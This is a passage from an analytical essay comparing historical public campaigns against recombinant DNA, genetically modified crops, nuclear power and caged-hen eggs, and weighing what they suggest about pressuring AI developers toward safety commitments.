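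Meanwhile, a board of nine citizens, none of them a research scientist, heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25. It unanimously recommended allowing the research under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. In February 1977 the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban, then adopted the board's rules nine to none. Vellucci voted for them but filed an affidavit recording his opposition (Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

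The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned experiments that needed more than P3 containment. Each institution's safety committee had to include a community member with no ties to the institution. Violations cost $200 a day, and the city's health commissioner could close the laboratory.

The council had real power over Harvard, but its arguments came from scientists, who had said publicly in 1974 that the work might be dangerous. Harvard's biologists also disagreed about the new laboratory. George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed it, debated the head of the biochemistry department before 500 people.

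The moratorium delayed one class of experiments at two universities by about seven months. The local rules lasted much longer and were still in force in 1980, when the council revived the citizens' board to consider commercial manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*).

A local ban could also send the work elsewhere. One councillor, Barbara Ackerman, warned that under a ban scientists would do the research in their basements in Belmont, a nearby town. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert was racing to make human insulin in bacteria. The NIH required the strictest containment for the team's method, so the team flew to a British military laboratory to do the work. A Californian company, Genentech, won the race using synthetic DNA, which the NIH guidelines did not cover.

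Harvard responded to the dispute by lobbying for federal control of the standards, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. AI developers that face different rules in several states have likewise asked for national ones.

### How protest entered German drug companies

German drug companies were among the first to explore the commercial uses of genetic engineering, but by the early 1990s several had fallen behind. In *From Streets to Suites*, Weber, Rao and Thomas (2009) investigated whether protest was responsible. They compared six companies between 1980 and 1990, using 295 newspaper articles, company documents, television footage and interviews with 18 executives, scientists, activists and lobbyists.

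The protesters seemed to have failed. They didn't win over executives or start a consumer boycott, and the law parliament finally passed in 1990 allowed most of what they opposed. German consumers showed no objection to genetically engineered drugs made abroad.

Protest nevertheless affected investment in two ways. First, it made genetic engineering embarrassing to support. Some scientists didn't tell their children what they worked on, because teachers would criticise them. Second, executives in chemicals or consumer products had little reason to defend a controversial technology that competed with their own projects for money, and some used the public's objections against colleagues who wanted it.

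Protest also made the investments riskier. Opponents filed objections to permits and sued. In the state of Hesse, a Green environment minister blocked permits for Hoechst, a large chemical and drug company. Approval took a few months for one company in Bavaria and at least four years for Hoechst in Frankfurt. One executive estimated that launching a drug a year late reduced its total return by 30%, while overspending the development budget by half reduced it by 10%.

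| Company | Main business in the 1980s | Exposure to protest | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoechst | Chemicals and drugs | High | Decided in 1988 to make future biotechnology investments abroad |
| Bayer | Chemicals and drugs | High | Set up production in California |
| BASF | Mainly chemicals | Medium | Put its main biotechnology research centre near Boston |
| Schering | Drugs and chemicals | High | Mostly held back, then bought two American companies in 1990 |
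| Boehringer Mannheim | Drugs | Low | Continued in Germany |
| Boehringer Ingelheim | Drugs | Low | Continued at its existing sites |

Schering and the two Boehringer companies later launched more biotechnology products than the larger, more diversified companies. The researchers concluded that access to patents and outside knowledge didn't explain the difference. But with only six companies, it is hard to separate the effect of protest from the effect of being a chemical company. American universities and start-ups would have attracted German investment even without the protests.

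The study still describes a way that protest can work without persuading executives, which campaigners could easily overlook. Delay makes a project less profitable, so executives can move its money to colleagues who have other uses for it. If so, protest should affect Google and Meta more than OpenAI or Anthropic, because Google and Meta have large businesses besides AI models. The expected difference is probably smaller now that Google and Meta have made AI central to their plans.

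### Supermarkets reject genetically modified food

In the 1990s activists shifted their attention from medicines to food. The American company Monsanto had developed soya that survived the company's weedkiller, and the first shipments reached Europe in 1996. That year the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. Many Europeans therefore had little confidence in official statements about food.

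Two British supermarkets began selling a clearly labelled purée made from genetically modified tomatoes in 1996, and it sold well at first because it was cheap. After environmental groups and newspapers campaigned against modified food, the frozen-food chain Iceland removed modified ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998. Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's, Tesco and the British arms of Unilever and Nestlé announced similar steps in spring 1999.

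The sociologist Rachel Schurman (2004) attributes much of the movement's success to the structure of the food industry. Supermarkets competed closely and sold many products under their own names, so each had a reputation to lose. They could replace modified soya with ordinary soya at little cost, and the modified kind offered customers no obvious benefit. As in the campaign against logging in old-growth forests, pressure on retailers hurt a producer that sold almost nothing directly to the public.

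Governments then closed much of the market. The European Union approved no new modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004, because several member states blocked approvals. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the delay at the World Trade Organization, which ruled in their favour in 2006. But there was still little market for these crops after the moratorium ended. In 2012 BASF moved the headquarters of its crop biotechnology business from Germany to North Carolina, and in 2013 Monsanto said it would withdraw its applications to grow new modified crops in the EU. More than half of the member states have since banned cultivation.

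European opposition to genetically modified crops has lasted more than 25 years and changed what developers do in Europe, but it didn't stop the technology. The area planted with these crops worldwide grew from about 40 million hectares in 1999 to about 190 million in 2019. Europe itself imports large quantities of modified soya for animal feed, though shoppers rarely see this on a label.

Gordon Conway, an elite insider, got one global promise from Monsanto. He was president of the Rockefeller Foundation, which funded crop research for poor countries. In June 1999 he asked Monsanto's board to renounce seeds engineered to produce sterile plants, which would have forced farmers to buy new seed every year. In October Monsanto's chief executive promised in an open letter to Conway not to commercialise them. Activists had already named the method "terminator technology" and made it notorious,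 so Conway was asking the company to drop a liability that was still years from the market.

### Why American utilities stopped ordering reactors

American utilities ordered 41 nuclear reactors in 1973, a record. They later cancelled more than 100, including every reactor ordered between 1974 and a small revival in the 2000s. The timing suggests that they cancelled mainly for financial reasons, though opponents of nuclear power sometimes take credit.

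Orders for US nuclear reactors collapsed after the 1973 oil crisis, when growth in electricity demand fell from about 7% a year to 3%. Utilities no longer needed so many power stations, and high interest rates made large projects expensive to finance. Orders had almost stopped by the time of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Public opinion also turned against nuclear power too late to explain the collapse, since voters in seven states rejected proposals to restrict it in 1976.

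Reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 also cost utilities about three times the original estimates on average, according to the Congressional Budget Office (2008). Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, accounted for most of the rise in American reactor construction costs.

Opposition was partly responsible for the costs, so the two explanations overlap. In 1971 environmentalists won a court case over a reactor at Calvert Cliffs, Maryland. The ruling forced regulators to examine environmental effects more thoroughly and interrupted licensing for about 18 months. Stricter safety rules required builders to change reactors already under construction. Opponents could delay a reactor even if they had little chance of winning an argument about nuclear power, and each delay added interest on borrowed money.

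Local opposition stopped the Shoreham reactor on Long Island, New York. After the Three Mile Island accident, federal regulators required an evacuation plan for every reactor, which gave Suffolk County something close to a veto. The county decided in 1983 that a safe evacuation was impossible and refused to take part in any plan, and the state's governor supported it. The utility finished the reactor at a cost of more than $5 billion but agreed in 1989 to close it before it had operated commercially.

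France had large and sometimes violent protests against nuclear power in the 1970s, but a state-owned utility still built more than 50 reactors. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt (1986) compared France, Sweden, West Germany and the United States, and argued that opponents achieved more where they could work through courts, parties and regulators.

### Germany closes its reactors

German opponents of nuclear power gained representation in government, which American opponents never had. In 1975 thousands of people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in the south-west, and the utility never built it. The movement then helped found the Green Party, which entered the national parliament in 1983.

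The Greens joined Germany's national government in 1998. Two years later the government agreed with the utilities to phase out nuclear power by limiting reactors' lives to an average of about 32 years, and parliament made this law in 2002. In 2010 a conservative-led government under Angela Merkel delayed the phase-out by extending the reactors' lives by an average of about 12 years.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. Within days Merkel suspended the extension and ordered the oldest reactors to shut down temporarily. Two weeks later her party lost power in Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for 58 years, and the state gained Germany's first Green premier. In June parliament voted by a huge majority to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The last three shut in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed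 Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Fukushima explains the timing of Germany's nuclear exit, but other countries kept their reactors after the same accident. Germany already had a large anti-nuclear movement, a party that could take the government's voters, and a recent exit law to return to. The protests of the 1970s therefore mattered in 2011, although they might have looked like a failure after the government extended reactor lifetimes in 2010.

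Germany's nuclear industry made the largest concession of the four, because the law ended nuclear power generation. Parliament imposed the phase-out on the utilities, and the state later agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion in compensation.

### Cage-free eggs

Most American and European laying hens once lived in small cages. In the 2010s a few professional animal welfare groups asked food companies to stop buying their eggs. A group such as The Humane League usually contacted the executives responsible at one company and offered to negotiate. If they refused, it organised petitions, protests and online criticism that named the company and often the executives. After the company conceded, the group praised it and moved on to a competitor.

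Each pledge made the next one easier to get. McDonald's promised in September 2015 to switch to cage-free eggs in the United States and Canada within ten years, and many other American companies made pledges over the following year. McDonald's reached its goal in the United States in early 2024.

*Corporate campaigns work* (Jamie Harris, 2023) quotes figures from Lewis Bollard of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Campaigners won about 3,000 new company policies on animal welfare in ten years. Almost 1,000 companies, or 88% of those that had promised to be cage-free by the end of 2022, had kept the promise. Open Philanthropy funded many of the campaigns, so it had an interest in a good result. The 88% also excludes many of the largest American buyers, which had set later deadlines and some of which have since fallen behind.

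About one in eight American laying hens was cage-free in 2016, and about two in five were by 2024. Laws explain part of this increase. Voters in Massachusetts in 2016 and California in 2018 approved bans on selling eggs from caged hens, which also gave companies less reason to break their cage-free pledges.

Many of the same groups then campaigned for companies to give chickens raised for meat more space and to use breeds that grow more slowly, which costs much more than changing the supply of one ingredient. More than 200 American companies promised to do so by 2024, but most missed the deadline, and KFC dropped its British commitment on breeds that year. This is one of the better natural tests of the concession rule, because the campaigners and their methods were similar but the demand was more expensive to meet.

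### Harris's case for copying the method

Harris, who had studied the history of several social movements, argued that people worried about AI should run similar campaigns. He thought AI had expert institutes at one extreme and small protest groups at the other, but lacked organisations in between. He wanted permanent, paid staff to keep continuous pressure on particular companies, starting with friendly meetings and using bad publicity if those failed. Confrontation isn't always necessary. Harris recalled that The Humane League's British branch, which had one member of staff, won about 50 commitments in its first year, mostly by asking for them.

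His other examples include opponents of the death penalty, who disrupted the supply of drugs for lethal injections. Asking companies to stop supplying AI developers with chips and computing power would probably work less well, because AI developers are among the chip makers' best customers, whereas executions brought drug companies almost no revenue.

Tyler Johnston had recently left The Humane League to explore campaigns on AI. He replied with the objection discussed earlier, that the method might work only where a concession has a limited cost. He also worried that campaigners did not yet have anything precise to ask for, such as an agreed standard for outside audits. Companies like vague promises because nobody can show when a company has broken one.

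Animal welfare groups had a similar problem, because they didn't know which slower-growing breeds were best. Companies therefore promised to use whichever breeds a trusted certifier, G.A.P., approved after research at the University of Guelph. An AI developer could likewise promise to run whatever tests an independent body later approves, and to publish the results. No such body existed in 2023, but California's new criteria for approving evaluators may eventually help to create one.

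Harris answered that a company's fear of falling behind could also help campaigners, who might threaten to waste its time or bring harsh regulation. He suggested targeting companies with many products. Microsoft, he argued, might be easier to pressure over its chatbot than OpenAI, because customers could boycott its other products. The case of the German drug companies also supports the idea that diversified companies are more vulnerable, though for a different reason.

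The cage-free record is good evidence that persistent campaigners can get AI companies to publish safety reports or accept auditors. It is much weaker evidence that they can get companies to slow AI down, because a restaurant that switches to cage-free eggs can still sell the same breakfast, while a developer that delays a model is holding back the product its customers pay for.

### Whether radical groups help moderate ones

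Harris also thought a movement benefits from having both radical and moderate groups. The more extreme groups, which social scientists call a radical flank, might make moderates look reasonable by contrast, or might make the whole movement look unreasonable.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, the first about animal rights and the second about climate change. Participants read about one group whose demands and tactics were either moderate or radical. A group with radical tactics might throw animal blood at delivery trucks or damage the property of fossil fuel companies. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

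Radical tactics by the first group raised support for the moderate group. In the climate experiment, average support on a 100-point scale was 73 instead of 69. The effect was small in both experiments, at about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The radical group lost support, but participants did not become less favourable to the wider cause.

Radical demands made no consistent difference to support for the moderates. Johnston noticed in 2023 that AI groups such as PauseAI had extreme demands but polite tactics. On this evidence, a peaceful group that wants to halt all large training runs does little to make a group that wants audits look moderate. Since then, Stop AI activists have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, which is closer to what the experiments tested.

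Later results are mixed. In an experiment reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a representative sample of 8,001 people in France read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, blocked transport or damaged infrastructure. More extreme action reduced support for the protesters and for climate policies, and did not increase support for a moderate group. *The activist's dilemma* (2020) reports six earlier experiments in which extreme action reduced support for the movement that used it, and in five of them for the cause too.

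Evidence from real protests is harder to interpret. Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* describes surveys of 1,415 British people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway for a week. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. But news about climate change could have caused both changes. In a 2025 review, Chamberlain and Madsen found effects in both directions and thought violence was more likely to do harm, according to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*.

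The French experiment is larger than the American ones and measured effects on policy, so campaigners shouldn't count on a radical flank to help. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which probably strengthened the contrast between them. In real disputes, opponents can tell the public that the groups are the same.

None of these studies tested executives. An executive with protesters outside the office may be more eager to reach an agreement with moderates than someone reading about the protesters online. For example, pressure from another environmental group apparently made Greenpeace a more appealing partner for Staples.

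### What the public added

In most of these disputes, the public pressured companies through someone with a more specific power, such as granting permits, signing purchasing contracts or voting in parliament.

| Dispute | Who applied the pressure, and how | What changed | How long it lasted | Core product at stake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Leading biologists, through a letter and a conference | Some experiments stopped; safety rules followed | Months for the pause; decades for the rules | No |
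| Cambridge | Residents and dissenting scientists, through the city council | Riskier work stopped; local rules followed | About seven months for the pause; years for the rules | No |
| German biotechnology | Activists and Greens, through permits, courts and the companies' internal politics | Some investment went abroad | Into the 1990s | Partly |
| Modified crops in Europe | Campaigners and shoppers, through supermarkets and governments | Developers largely gave up on new crops for Europe | More than 25 years | Not for supermarkets; yes for developers |
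| US nuclear power | Mostly costs and weak demand; opponents added delay | Orders stopped | About 30 years | Yes |
| German nuclear power | Voters and Greens, through parliament after an accident | All reactors closed | Since 2023 | Yes |
| Cage-free eggs | Small professional groups, through executives | Food companies changed suppliers | About ten years so far | No |

Companies gave up a core product because a law, a lost market or the cost of continuing forced them to, not because campaigners persuaded them. Voluntary concessions came from companies that could afford them, like the supermarkets, or from scientists who all stopped together.

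Public opposition also strengthened people who already wanted a change or had something to gain from one. In Cambridge, it gave dissenting biologists a vote they could not have won inside Harvard. In German drug companies, it helped executives who wanted to spend the money on chemicals. AI developers have such people too, including safety researchers who want more computing power for their work. Public pressure may give them better arguments even if their chief executive dismisses the protesters.

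### Where AI differs

There were thousands of egg buyers, so campaigners could start with the easiest and use each success to press the next company. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, which makes an agreement like the one in 1974 easier to negotiate but more vulnerable to a single refusal. Berg's colleagues also had a common funder that could punish them. AI developers mostly raise money from investors who expect growth, and antitrust law discourages the developers from agreeing on limits.

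Governments had weaker military reasons to oppose most of these concessions. Giving up modified maize or cage eggs does not weaken a country's defences. Recombinant DNA did have military uses, but the scientists at Asilomar largely avoided discussing them. Cobb (2025) points out in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was not there. The Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to make such weapons using genetic engineering. Open laboratories observed the 1974 moratorium, but military laboratories might not observe a voluntary pause in AI.

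International rivalry is also stronger in AI. European and American biologists trusted each other enough to work on similar guidelines. When Germany closed its reactors, it could import electricity or burn coal, and no rival gained a strategic advantage. Many American officials believe, rightly or wrongly, that China would gain one from a pause in AI development.

Work also moved when only one place restricted it, from Cambridge, Massachusetts, to Britain, from Frankfurt to France and Belgium, and later from Germany to North Carolina. Moving let Hoechst and Bayer continue their research, though they had trouble coordinating it afterwards because it was scattered. An AI company can move a planned data centre to another state more easily than Hoechst could rebuild its research abroad.

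### Why famous cases mislead

People remember these disputes partly because something changed. In 2002 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, called for a moratorium on new nanomaterials, but few remember this because governments didn't impose one. So a collection of famous campaigns will make pressure look more effective than it usually is. Studies of boycotts that rely on newspaper reports have the same problem, as does research on radical flanks. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth and the sociologist Kurt Schock say this research "tends to reflect biases of case selection and context" (quoted by Simpson and colleagues).

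Looking at the same movement elsewhere helps correct this. American campaigners also opposed genetically modified crops, but more than 90% of the country's soya is now modified. French protesters against nuclear power mostly lost. Campaigners for the welfare of meat chickens used the methods that had worked for eggs and got many promises that companies then broke.

A fairer estimate of success would include every demand campaigners made, even those no newspaper reported. Cage-free campaigns come closest to allowing this, because they produce dated pledges that anyone can check. Even there, the 88% covers only companies that had already made a pledge and excludes those that campaigners asked but that didn't agree.
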